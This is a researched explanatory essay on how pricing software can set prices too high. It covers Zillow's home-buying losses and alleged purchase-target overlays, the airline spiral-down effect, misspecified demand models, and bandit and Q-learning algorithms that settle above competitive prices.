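In an experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, participants set up the simplified repricer as they liked. Two of these repricers then competed for 50 periods, taking turns to set their prices, and the cheaper one made the sale. Participants could not change their rules during the game. The researchers gave some participants the kind of warning about price wars that repricing firms publish, and gave others a ready-made rule that matched the rival's price. Most of these changes raised prices, and the matching rule led to the highest average price. Prices were higher mainly because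 people picked higher starting prices and less aggressive rules, as the arithmetic of matching would suggest. They did not creep upwards within a game. Advice from a language model brought no further increase.

More recent field data show Amazon following its rivals' price increases. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals* reports a 2026 working paper by Eunsun Kim, a doctoral student who recorded the prices of 216 products at major online retailers about every two hours from November 2024 to June 2025. Amazon's chance of raising its own retail price was roughly 10% without a rival's increase and more than 30% shortly after one. About 40% of Amazon's responses matched the rival's new price to within about a dollar or 1%. A shared cause, such as a supplier's price rise, could explain some of this, although Amazon's increases clustered in the first few hours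 after the rival's. Two weeks later, rivals had kept two-thirds of the increases that Amazon matched and about half of those it didn't.

The effect of repricers on buyers depends on which pricing rules interact. In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi studied around 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, for more than two months. They found that sellers using algorithms could raise or lower the Buy Box price.

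## Proxy targets: how Zillow came to overpay for homes

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, bought thousands of homes at prices it had set too high. By contrast, nobody had to pay the runaway prices for *The Making of a Fly*.

In April 2018 Zillow started "instant buying", or iBuying, four years after its main rival, Opendoor, had launched. An instant buyer makes a quick cash offer for a home, does some repairs and resells it. Zillow called its version Zillow Offers and closed it in November 2021 after heavy losses on homes it had recently bought.

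### From estimate to resale

*Order* (Zilly, 2022), written by the federal judge in a later shareholder lawsuit, summarises how Zillow made offers on homes. An owner looked up the home's Zestimate, Zillow's automated estimate of its current value, and asked for an offer. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate. Computer models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time, and Zillow made an initial offer based on these predictions. If the owner accepted, an inspector identified the repairs the home needed, and Zillow subtracted their cost from its final offer. It then bought the home, repaired it and listed it for sale. From February 2021, Zillow used the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets, with no pricing expert at that stage.

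Zillow planned to make money from fees and related services such as title insurance, not from rising house prices. On its earnings call of 2 November 2021, chief executive Rich Barton said the aim had been to become a "market maker", not a "market risk taker". Zillow wanted its average result per home to stay within 200 basis points (2%) of break-even, which is a gain or loss of at most $6,000 on a $300,000 home. To stay within that range, it had to forecast home prices three to six months ahead.

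With margins that thin, the business needed many homes. When Barton returned as chief executive in February 2019, he announced a goal of buying and selling 5,000 a month. The deadline was 2024, according to the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) that the shareholder Jeremy Jaeger filed on behalf of other investors.

The number of homes bought is a reasonable proxy for long-run profit as long as the offers are fair, because costs per home fall as more owners decide to sell. But any buyer can get more homes by paying more. Once managers raise offers to reach a purchase target, a rise in purchases no longer indicates future profit.

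### The losses of 2021

Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter. On 18 October, Zillow said it would sign no new purchase contracts that year because of a backlog of repairs. But it had already committed to buying thousands of homes, and it bought another 8,594 in the fourth quarter.

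In a press release of 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about 25% of its workforce (about 1,600 jobs). It also wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. According to the complaint, there were just over 9,700 of these homes, so the write-down averaged about $31,000 per home. Fortune (2022) gives the example of a home that Zillow bought for $350,000, relisted almost immediately at $366,000 and sold three months later for $329,000, a loss of 6% before closing and holding costs.

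The write-downs were smaller than Zillow expected. In November it forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, for a total of at least $544 million. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2021, reports write-downs of $407.9 million for the year, in which the company sold 15,436 homes. Zillow had other costs, including interest, staff and $72.2 million for restructuring. Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Comes Off The Ropes Swinging With Solid Q4 IMT Performance* puts the full cost of the home-buying business in 2021 at $881 million.

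### A forecast that missed in both directions

Zillow's own explanation is that it could not forecast house prices accurately enough. Barton told investors that the result per home had swung from a gain of 576 basis points in the second quarter to an expected loss of 500 to 700 in the fourth. Another speaker on the call, evidently chief financial officer Allen Parker, said that Zillow's forecasts did not keep up with the rapid rise in house prices early in the year, and the company decided to buy faster. In the second half, prices kept rising but much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had paid too much.

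Comments from Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, support this account. Wolf said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models", and was not surprised that models had struggled to predict prices during the pandemic.

Home prices were still rising, which is a problem for this explanation. Leaving costs aside, a buyer who pays what a home is currently worth does not lose 6% on it in a rising market, so Zillow must have paid more than many of its homes were worth at the time. A forecast made in good faith could have led it to do so, because its offers included expected price changes. Suppose its models predicted that prices would rise by 2% a month for four months, and Zillow paid the full predicted value. If prices then rose by only 0.5% a month, Zillow would have paid about 6% too much.

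A company whose forecasting errors average zero over a year can still lose a lot of money, because it buys most of its homes when its offers are too high. In the first quarter, when Zillow's forecasts were too low, it earned 549 basis points on the homes it sold but bought only 1,856. In the third quarter, when it was paying too much, it bought five times as many.

### Why owners accept the wrong offers

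The same imbalance arises among individual homes. Sellers who know more than the buyer about what they are selling tend to accept offers that are too generous and refuse the rest, which economists call adverse selection.

Suppose half the homes in a neighbourhood are worth $280,000 and half are worth $320,000, because of differences that the owners know about but the software has no data on, such as a leaking roof or a new kitchen. The software values every home at $300,000, which is right on average. If Zillow offers that price, only the owners of the $280,000 homes accept, so Zillow overpays by $20,000 on every purchase.

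Instant buying can still make money, because some owners will take less for a quick and certain sale. Suppose 100 owners would each accept $15,000 less than their home is worth, and half the homes are worth $280,000 and half $320,000. If Zillow offers every owner $265,000, it buys the 50 less valuable homes and makes $750,000 before costs. If it offers $305,000, it buys all 100, which are worth $300,000 on average, and loses $500,000. A manager with a profit target would choose the low offer, but one with a target of 80 homes would need the high one.

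Zillow was exposed to this problem. According to the *Form 10-K*, the Zestimate's median error was 2.65% for homes on the market but 7.26% for those that were not, and Zillow told Fortune that most of the homes it bought had not yet been listed. On a $300,000 home, an error of 7.26% is almost $22,000. Pricing experts and inspections should have caught some of these errors. Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted one. Adverse selection would produce a low acceptance rate, but so would low offers. A proper test would compare the later sale prices of the homes Zillow bought with those of the homes whose owners turned it down.

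Adverse selection alone cannot explain the sudden losses, because it was presumably just as severe in the first half of 2021, when Zillow was making more than 5% per home. But it may have become worse that summer. A former renovations manager says in the complaint that by June or July Zillow often waived some or all of the usual deduction for repairs. That deduction had protected Zillow when owners knew of defects that the estimate missed.

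### Project Ketchup

The shareholders blame the purchase target. Their complaint relies on five anonymous former employees and on reports in The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Business Insider, so the claims that follow are allegations.

By the spring of 2021 Zillow was well behind its annual plan for purchases and was losing ground to Opendoor. A senior vice president reportedly told a meeting, "This is code red". Yet profits on home sales were more than twice what Zillow had expected. A former data scientist said the company concluded that it was making too much money on each home and not winning enough of the market. Zillow's target band had an upper limit as well as a lower one, and a gain of 549 basis points was far above the upper limit. Higher offers would both bring the margin back towards the band and increase purchases.

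Zillow responded with Project Ketchup, a pun on "catch up". The company allegedly added "overlays" to its offers, which were automatic increases to the prices set by its algorithm and pricing analysts. The data scientist believed that the first overlay, around the end of May, raised offers by about 400 basis points on average, and that the total had reached 700 to 800 by July. On a $300,000 home, 700 basis points is $21,000, more than three times the largest loss within Zillow's band.

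An analyst who priced homes in the western United States said that in about March, the system began adding around $10,000 to roughly one offer in ten. By September it was adding money to 90% of offers, and the largest addition the analyst could recall was $100,000. It added $75,000 to the analyst's $800,000 price for one home. Analysts could change other numbers in the pricing spreadsheet but not the addition. When managers asked why certain homes had not sold after 60 or 90 days, the analyst always concluded that the addition was to blame. That conclusion calls for some caution, because Zillow rated the analyst partly on the accuracy of these valuations.

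The drive for volume allegedly affected repairs too. One former manager said the average repair budget in some markets fell from $8,000–$10,000 to about $4,500, and another former employee said Zillow cut its rates for contractors by about 20%. Many contractors refused the work, and homes stood empty awaiting repairs. Business Insider reported that each home cost Zillow about $225 a day to hold. At that rate, a 90-day delay would cost about $20,000, nearly as much as a 7% overlay on a $300,000 home. Zillow blamed the backlog on shortages of labour and supplies, although Parker told investors that the company had also overestimated how quickly it could expand.

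Managers saw the benefits of higher offers long before the losses. A dashboard showed them daily how purchases compared with the plan, but a loss appeared only when Zillow sold a home or revised its expected sale price, often months later. The data scientist thought the project unofficially ended around August, once it was clear that Zillow would meet its annual target, but did not think the company removed the overlay then.

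The former employees disagree about what the overlay was. The data scientist said that Zillow did not change its algorithms and added the increase on top. The analyst believed that the additions reflected where the machine learning team expected home values to be in 60 to 90 days, but could not give a specific basis for this. When analysts complained that the additions were too high, the machine learning team insisted they were correct. If the analyst is right, the overlay was at least partly a forecast, and the shareholders' explanation overlaps with Zillow's.

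### What the courts have and have not decided

No court has ruled on whether overlays caused the losses. In December 2022 Judge Zilly let the lawsuit go ahead, except for the claims about two statements. At that stage he had to accept the shareholders' factual allegations as true, so his order is not evidence that they are true.

In August 2024 Judge Zilly allowed the case to proceed as a class action. He noted in the ruling that Zillow's disclosed average overpayment, 5% to 7%, was about the same as the overlays. The similarity is suggestive, but he took both figures from the complaint and did not decide whether one had caused the other.

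An appeals court upheld the class action in September 2025. Its decision, reprinted in the *Appendix* to Zillow's Supreme Court petition, contains the best sign that overlays existed. According to the judges, Zillow argued that it "never revealed the use of manual overlays" until after the period covered by the lawsuit. That argument makes little sense if there were no overlays. But the quoted wording is the judges', and it doesn't show how large the overlays were or what they were for.

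On 5 October 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in an investor class action (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Zillow's lawyers had told the justices that the company disclosed the risks of a new business that "simply did not work out". On 28 October, Zillow agreed to settle the case for $212.5 million in cash. It did not admit wrongdoing and expects insurance to cover about $48 million (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The settlement still needs a judge's approval.

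Also, the lawsuit was about what Zillow told its shareholders, so a verdict against the company would have shown that it misled investors, not that the overlays were a mistake.

### How much each explanation can account for

Going from a gain of 576 basis points to a loss of 500 to 700 is a drop of 1,076 to 1,276. Overlays averaging 700 to 800 basis points could explain more than half of it. The rest, roughly 276 to 576 basis points, would have to come from slower price growth, repair delays or worse selection.

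On its own, the first overlay looks sensible. Subtracting 400 basis points from the second quarter's gain of 576 leaves 176, which is inside Zillow's band. Subtracting the full 700 to 800 leaves a loss of 124 to 224, close to the bottom of the band. This calculation assumes that the second quarter's margin was normal and that every home sold in the fourth quarter carried the full overlay, and both assumptions are doubtful. Still, it suggests that Zillow may have earned unusually large profits because prices were rising fast, taken them as a sign that it was bidding too low, and raised its bids shortly before the rise slowed.

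The forecast and the target each explain only part of Zillow's losses. The target better explains why Zillow raised its offers so much and bought so many homes at the higher prices, while the slowdown helps explain why it lost so much on each home. Without the overlay, Zillow's offers would have been 7% lower and many owners would have refused them, so it would have bought fewer homes and lost money on fewer.

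Opendoor faced the same housing market as Zillow and bought more homes in the third quarter of 2021, but it took no comparable write-down that year. This suggests that an unpredictable market was not the only cause of Zillow's losses. Opendoor may also have avoided some of the repair problems, since contractors told Business Insider that it often paid more than Zillow for the same work. But Opendoor had to make large write-downs of its own when the housing market turned in 2022, so price forecasting is a real risk in this business even for a company that did better than Zillow in 2021.

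### Forecasting error or bad objective

Whether this case counts as a bug, a bad forecast, a bad objective or intended harm depends on what the overlay represented. The software apparently added the amounts Zillow told it to add, so there is no sign of a bug. If Zillow meant those amounts as predictions of future prices, the losses were mostly a forecasting error. If they were a surcharge to attract more sellers, a better forecast would not have removed them, because Zillow added them on top of the forecast. In that case the objective was misspecified from Zillow's own point of view, since Zillow rejected the result by closing the business.

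There is also some evidence that Zillow overpaid on purpose. One former manager said that senior colleagues in the region described the overpayment as deliberate, and the data scientist heard that Zillow had an "increased appetite for risk". A company can reasonably accept small losses for a time to win customers from a rival, but it is much less likely that Zillow knowingly accepted losses large enough to end the business.

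Other people may have been harmed even while the plan was working. Fortune argues that Zillow probably helped push up prices and often outbid people looking for a home to live in. Zillow disputes that it competed with them.

If the shareholders are right, the algorithm and the analysts had arrived at lower prices, and managers raised them to meet a purchase target. That is nearly the opposite of the usual account, which Fortune also gives when it blames a "trigger-happy algorithm".

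In this version, the algorithm was also at fault. Its forecasts had been too low in the spring, so the managers began by correcting a real error. Their correction was also automated, and the analyst who priced the $800,000 home could not remove the extra $75,000. The overlay therefore overrode both the model and the people who valued individual homes.

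## Pricing systems that learn from data their own prices shaped

Zillow's forecasts went wrong when the housing market changed, but a pricing system can also go wrong in a stable market, because it learns from sales that its own earlier prices produced. The software estimates how demand depends on price, charges the price that looks best, records what sells and estimates again. If its demand model contains a false assumption, the prices it recommends can produce the sales it predicted. The data then seem to confirm the assumption, and collecting more data doesn't correct it.

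### The spiral-down effect

Airlines sell similar seats on the same flight at different fares, so they must decide how many to hold back for people who will pay full fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses an airline that bases this number on past full-fare sales. The airline overlooks that some of its customers pay full fare only when the cheap seats are gone.

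The standard formula is Littlewood's rule, named after an employee of the British airline BOAC who devised it in 1972. Selling a seat now at the cheap fare *f*₂ brings in *f*₂ for certain. Holding it back brings in the full fare *f*₁, but only if enough full-fare customers turn up. The airline should therefore reserve ℓ seats, where

P(*D* > ℓ) = *f*₂ / *f*₁

and *D* is the number of full-fare customers. If the fares are $100 and $70, it keeps reserving seats until the chance of needing one more falls to 70%. For full-fare demand that averages 75 and varies as random arrivals do, the answer is 70 seats. The rule works well if cheap and full-fare customers are separate groups and the cheap ones book first, because *D* then doesn't depend on ℓ.

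*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004), an early version of the work, includes an example with 100 seats, fares in this ratio and about 150 customers. The airline believes that 75 of them want cheap seats and 75 want full-fare seats. In fact, 50 buy only cheap seats, 50 buy only full-fare seats, and 50 buy a cheap seat if one is available and a full-fare seat otherwise.

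The spiral is easy to follow by hand if the flexible customers book first, each group turns up in its average number, and the airline re-estimates demand after every flight. The airline starts by reserving 70 seats for full-fare customers and selling 30 cheaply. Thirty flexible customers take the cheap seats and the other 20 pay full fare, as do the 50 customers who always pay it. The airline expected 75 full-fare customers but records 70, so Littlewood's rule now gives a reserve of 65. On the next flight, 35 flexible customers get cheap seats, recorded full-fare demand drops to 65, and the rule gives 61. The reserve then falls to 57, 53 and 49, and stops at 46, by which time every flexible customer flies on a cheap ticket. Revenue falls from $9,100 a flight to $8,380, so the airline would have earned more by keeping its first estimate, even though that estimate was wrong.

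Kleywegt and colleagues simulated a harsher version. Random numbers of each type of customer booked, with the cheap-only customers first, the flexible ones next and the full-fare-only ones last. The airline learned only from the full-fare tickets it sold. Those sales can hardly exceed the number of seats reserved for them, so they understate demand even before any flexible customer switches to a cheap seat. The best policy was to reserve 95 seats. The airline started by reserving 100, but over some 2,000 flights its reserve fell to the worst possible level, at which it sold nearly every seat at the cheap fare.

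### Leaving out the rival

Many pricing models estimate how a seller's sales depend on its own price and leave competitors out. This can do harm even when the data come from a competitive market, although some specialists have suggested that the harm is small because such data already reflect what competitors do. The two-seller market in which the first seller sells q₁ = 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ shows the problem. The competitive price there is 4 and the joint-profit price is 6.

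Suppose the two prices have always moved together. Every sale in the first seller's records then lies on the line q = 12 − p. If the seller treats this line as its demand curve, its estimated profit is p × (12 − p), which peaks at a price of 6. If the rival's price has instead stayed at 4, the records lie on q = 16 − 2p, and the estimated profit, p × (16 − 2p), peaks at a price of 4.

Both lines fit their data perfectly. A seller that sets its price at 6 based on the first line expects to sell 6 units and, with the rival also at 6, does sell 6. The seller would discover the mistake only by changing its price while the rival kept charging 6. A cut to 5 would sell 8 units, where the first line predicts 7.

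In between, suppose that whenever the first seller's price was 1 higher, the rival's was on average ρ higher. A price rise of 1 then seems to cost 2 − ρ sales instead of 2, an error that statisticians call omitted-variable bias. A seller who believes that each extra 1 on the price costs *B* sales will raise the price until sales equal *B* × p. If both sellers make the same error and charge the same price, each really sells 12 − p, so

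12 − p = (2 − ρ) × p, which gives p = 12 / (3 − ρ)

The price is 4 when ρ is 0, 4.8 when ρ is one half, and 6 when ρ is 1. If the sellers' prices tended to move in opposite directions, ρ would be negative and the price would be below 4. The price therefore depends on whether the prices of sellers who never communicate would move together.

*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) studies two sellers who each keep re-estimating a demand model from their own past prices and sales, without explicitly accounting for the other seller. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate, prices may converge to the competitive price, the price that maximizes their joint profit, or one of many others that depend on where the sellers started. The sellers can end up earning more than they would with correct models.

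This shows only that such an outcome is possible. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) point out that in the case closest to theirs, Cooper and colleagues chose a short price history for each target price so that the system would freeze at that price. In the starting histories that led to high prices, the two sellers' prices already moved together.

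### How independent programs fall into step

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, found one way for the link to arise by itself. Their sellers used a bandit algorithm, a program that tries out different options and gradually favours the ones that pay best. In its basic form, the program gives each price a score,

average profit so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of the current round and *n* is how often the program has charged that price. The second term is large for prices it has rarely tried, so it comes back to them now and then. It always charges the price with the highest score. For a monopolist facing stable demand, this method is certain to find the best price eventually. Hansen and colleagues let two such programs compete, with neither taking any account of the other's price.

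The programs chose among 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00, in a market where the competitive price was $0.40 and the price that maximized joint profit was $0.80. Each simulation ran for two million rounds. When random noise in profits was ten times as large as the biggest profit signal, the median final price was $0.47. It was $0.64 when noise and signal were equal, and $0.75 when noise was a tenth of the signal. The two programs' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of the noisiest simulations and 69% of the least noisy.

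The reason is clearest in an extreme case that Hansen and colleagues solved mathematically, with only two possible prices and no noise. In the market above, let the programs choose between 4 and 6. They earn 36 each if both charge 6 and 32 each if both charge 4. If they charge different prices, the one charging 4 earns 40 and the one charging 6 earns 24. Once each program has tried both prices, in whatever order, the two hold identical records. Identical programs with identical records make identical choices, so from the third round on they always charge the same price. Each then records 36 when it charges 6 and 32 when it charges 4, and never again records the 40 it could earn by undercutting. The share of rounds at the low price shrinks towards zero.

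These prices stay high because each seller is wrong about its own demand, not because programs learn to punish a rival's price cuts, as they do in the better-known experiments with Q-learning. Each seller's error lowers its own profit. In the least noisy simulations, each program made only 81% of the profit it could have made against the prices its rival was charging.

The effect disappears when the programs stop setting prices in step. Noisy demand puts them out of step by giving them different records. Deliberate randomness works even better. When the programs charged a random price in 1% of rounds and otherwise the price with the best average so far, the median price stayed at $0.41 or $0.42 however little noise there was. Hansen and colleagues also kept prices in step by having one seller copy the other's price in real time, and prices were then high at every noise level.

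Hansen and colleagues looked for the pattern in a real market, using Amazon price records collected by Chen, Mislove and Wilson. They compared the prices of the two most prominent sellers of each of 830 products. For some products the two prices moved almost in lockstep, and for others they were unrelated. Where demand was steadiest, judging by how regularly new reviews arrived, the two sellers' prices were more closely linked and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. This result fits their theory, but it also fits many other explanations, since the data don't show the sellers' software or costs. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism is the cause.

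### High prices from separate experiments

Baek and colleagues show that prices can come to move together even outside the special case of two copies of the same program in a market with little noise. Their sellers first set random prices for a period, independently of one another, much as managers might have set prices by hand before buying the software. After that, each seller repeatedly fits a straight line to its own prices and sales and charges the best price implied by that line.

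The sharpest result covers sellers who start around the same average price, in the limit where early prices vary very little and the software runs for a very long time. For the two-seller market, it implies that sellers who start around 5 stay at 5, while sellers who start around 3, below the competitive price, raise their prices past 4 and end at 6.

The climb from 3 to 6 is surprising because the early data are good. In those data, the rival's price is unrelated to the seller's own, so each seller estimates its demand about correctly and raises its price towards 3.75, its best reply to a rival at 3. But both sellers do this at the same time, so their records now include a period in which both prices rose and each seller appeared to lose few sales by charging more. Each seller therefore raises its price again after its next estimate, and this new joint rise reinforces the error.

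Prices also end up above the competitive level if the sellers' average starting prices are similar, but not identical, and lie on the same side of that level. More random variation at the start weakens the effect, because it gives each seller more evidence about what happens when it changes its price alone. The outcome also depends on chance. In simulations that began just below the competitive price, about a quarter of runs stayed near it and most of the rest went close to the joint-profit price. Baek and colleagues got high prices again in simulations of Greater Boston's rental market, with demand based on real data, though this shows only that the mechanism could work there.

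Continuing to experiment seems to be the best protection. In Light and Wang's *Experimentation, Biased Learning, and Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026), sellers keep running A/B tests, which compare sales at two prices, and fit a line to their own results, as Baek's sellers do. According to Baek and colleagues, prices in that model settle at the competitive level if the sellers' tests are independent and above it only if the tests are correlated. So a seller can cheaply correct its estimate if it keeps varying its price at random times indefinitely. But it may not want to, because two mistaken sellers charging 6 earn more than two well-informed sellers charging 4. Hansen and colleagues remark that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified".

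### An airline that worked around its own model

An extended form of Littlewood's rule is still in use. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) studies a large US airline that shared its sales data, internal forecasts and pricing system's code on condition of anonymity. The January 2023 version of the paper covers nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes.

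The code had hardly changed in 25 years. It treats each flight as if passengers could not choose a competitor's flight or the same airline's next departure. It also lumps all future demand into a single later period, although the airline reruns the calculation every day.

The pricing department draws up a list of possible fares, and the revenue management department forecasts demand. The code uses both to set how many seats to offer at each fare. If a flight has plenty of empty seats, the code defaults to the lowest fare on the list, even when a higher one would bring in more money. According to the revenue managers' own demand models, the lowest fare was too low in 98% of the sample, meaning that the airline could have charged more without losing enough passengers to reduce revenue.

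The revenue managers could not change the fares, so they inflated the forecasts. A higher forecast of later bookings makes the code hold back more seats, which raises today's price. Forecast bookings exceeded actual ones by 15% on average, and the excess shrank from nearly 25% about twelve weeks before departure to 8% near the end. The inflated forecasts helped, but according to the airline's models, 38% of flights were still priced too low.

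Correcting only one of these faults would have reduced the airline's revenue. Hortaçsu and colleagues made their own estimates of passenger demand on 39 routes where no competitor flew nonstop, then ran the airline's code on simulated flights. When they removed the fares that were too low according to the revenue managers' models, revenue fell by 5%, because those models were also wrong. Making the forecasts less inflated also lowered revenue, while inflating them by a further 50% or more raised it by less than 1%. Each department was doing about as well as it could, given the code and what the other department did.

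They then compared the airline with an ideal one that sets all fares centrally, accounts for passengers switching between its own flights and plans for its own later price changes. On routes with at most two flights a day, the ideal airline earned 14% more revenue. The real airline could not easily have collected this extra revenue, because the full calculation is far beyond any computer for a network of that size. On these estimates, leisure travellers would have been 8% better off and business travellers 23% worse off, and the combined benefit to passengers and airline would have been about 6% lower than under the airline's faulty pricing.

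### A fault of the model or of the objective?

The spiral-down effect counts as a forecasting error, because correct beliefs would have prevented it. An airline that wanted only to maximise revenue would have reserved 95 seats if it had known about the 50 flexible customers. Omitting the rival is also an error of belief, since two sellers who knew their true demand and each maximised its own immediate profit would end up at 4. These errors differ from Zillow's because they lie in the form of the model. Next month's sales will correct a wrong forecast of that month's house prices, but more sales data will not add a missing rival to a pricing formula.

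The distinction is less clear from the programmer's side. The software has no data on true profit at prices it hasn't charged, so it maximises a formula such as p × (12 − p), which includes the demand model. The programmer may have left the rival's price out of that formula because they wrongly believed rivals didn't matter. They may also have known that rivals matter but found rivals' prices hard to collect, in which case the omission is a design choice, like Zalando's decision to model each article separately. The formula and the resulting prices are the same either way.

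At the airline, the forecast had become part of the objective. Revenue managers deliberately raised it to change prices, so it was more like the exchange rate α that Zalando's staff set by hand than a prediction of how many people would fly. Correct beliefs would have increased revenue only if the airline had put them into the forecasts, the fare list and the code at the same time, and even then the code did not explicitly maximise revenue. An auditor who checked only the forecasts would have found a 15% error, but correcting that error alone would have lost the airline money.

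## Learning algorithms that keep prices high without being told to

The bandit programs that Hansen and colleagues tested ignored the rival's price, so they could not retaliate against a price cut. A program that records the rival's last price could learn to retaliate. In the two-seller example, a seller who cuts from 6 to 4 earns 40 for one period instead of 36. If the rival then charges 4 as well, each earns 32. The seller who cut gains 4 once and loses 4 in every period of retaliation, so the cut loses money overall if retaliation lasts at least two periods.

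Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs can learn to keep prices high by trial and error. They rewarded each program with its own profit and told it nothing about the market or about cooperating. Economists often use "algorithmic collusion" to mean prices above the competitive level, set by learning algorithms that nobody designed to produce them. But Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of reward and punishment supports them, and most of the later dispute is about whether their programs learned such a scheme.

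### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. Each row stands for a situation, or state, and each column for a price. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that state, with later profit counting for less. In the 2020 experiment, the state was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

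In every period the program goes through the same steps:

1. It finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest number in that row, and sometimes picks a price at random.
3. It receives its profit, and the two new prices determine its next row.
4. It updates the single cell it has just used.

The update formula is

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next row)

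The learning rate α sets how far one result can move the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. At the experiment's standard δ of 0.95, profit earned about 14 periods from now counts half as much as profit today.

Suppose a program with α = 0.15 sells in the market above, and both sellers charged 6 last period. For that state, its table holds 720 for charging 4 and 719 for staying at 6, so it cuts its price to 4 and earns 40. It then moves to the row for "I charged 4, the rival charged 6". If the rival has tended to retaliate, the values in that row will be low. Say the highest is 700. The program updates its value for charging 4 to 0.85 × 720 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.95 × 700), or about 717.8. The price cut earned the most profit possible in one period, but its estimated value is now below 719, so the program will stay at 6 the next time both prices are 6.

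Without last period's prices in the table, the program would have no row for the case where a rival has just cut its price, so it could not respond to the cut. The program also has to try random prices, because a cell that starts with a misleadingly low number stays wrong until the program tries it. Calvano and colleagues set the chance of a random price at e^(−βt), where *t* is the number of the period, so the programs choose almost every price at random at first and do so less often over time. In the setting they studied most closely (β = 0.000004), the programs were still choosing half their prices at random after about 173,000 periods.

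A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best policy if it explores enough. This is not guaranteed when two Q-learners share a market, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. Researchers have to run them to find out whether they settle, and at what price.

### Where prices settled

The simulated buyers chose between the two products and buying nothing. Seller 1's sales followed a standard formula, the logit model:

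q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Each unit cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximizes joint profit was about 1.93. The programs could choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the joint-profit price. Calvano and colleagues combined each of 100 values of α with each of 100 values of β and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. They stopped a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this condition, taking between 400,000 and several million periods. The average was 850,000 for values of α and β in the middle of their ranges.

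Their measure of success is the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per seller at the end, π_N is profit at the competitive price and π_M is profit at the joint-profit price. It is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they do as well as a single owner would. Across the combinations of α and β, the average gain ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

A gain of 0.85 means each seller earns about 44% more than under competition. When both programs settled on the same price, it was often 1.78, which is 21% above the competitive price. According to the demand formula, buyers purchase 12% fewer units at that price than under competition.

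The gain fell but did not disappear when the market became more complicated. It was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Large random swings in demand reduced the gain to 0.70, as did offering 100 prices instead of 15. The biggest obstacle was a competitor that entered and left at random, which pushed the gain below 0.6 and made price cuts profitable in a sizable fraction of cases.

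Two control experiments give better evidence of the cause. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't retaliate, priced only slightly above the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to future profits had little to lose from retaliation, and their gain fell to 0.16 at δ = 0.35. Up to 0.12 of that could come from rounding, because the 15 allowed prices did not include the exact competitive price. The gain rose slightly as δ fell further, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

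### The forced price cut

Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to charge less for a single period. The other program kept following the strategy it had learned, and the first returned to its own learned strategy in the next period.

In a session where both prices have settled at 1.78, the most profitable one-period cut is to about 1.6, which by the demand formula raises that period's profit by about 10%. When one program was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own by 13% on average in the next period, which from 1.78 is a cut to about 1.54. The rival's response was the same whatever the size of the original cut. Both prices then rose gradually, and in most cases they were back at their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4%, and cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of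 cases.

After a small forced cut, both programs priced even lower in the next period before prices recovered. This is what a price war would look like, and a simple drift back to earlier prices would not explain it. Punishment was also harsher at the settings of α and β where profits were higher (a correlation of 0.76).

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) object that such a pattern does not prove that punishment is holding prices up. They give a counterexample with two prices, high and low. If the first seller cuts its price, both charge the low price once and then return to the high one, so the cut loses money. But if the second seller cuts its price, the first goes on charging the high price. The second could therefore undercut forever without being punished, and it keeps its price high only because it has not learned this. A researcher who forced a cut only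 on the first seller would see what looks like successful collusion.

Den Boer and colleagues also ran the Q-learners with only two prices, which let them classify every outcome. In 41% of 1,000 simulations, both programs learned to charge the high price if their last prices had matched and the low price otherwise. This strategy punishes a price cut with one period of low prices, then returns to the high price. In another 2.4%, they learned to respond to any cut by charging the low price forever. About 53% of simulations ended in pairs of strategies that were not best replies to each other, even though both sellers charged the high price around 75% of the time overall. So a good part of the high pricing in this market was not sustained by an effective threat to punish price cuts. Den Boer and colleagues do not say that the same proportions hold with 15 prices.

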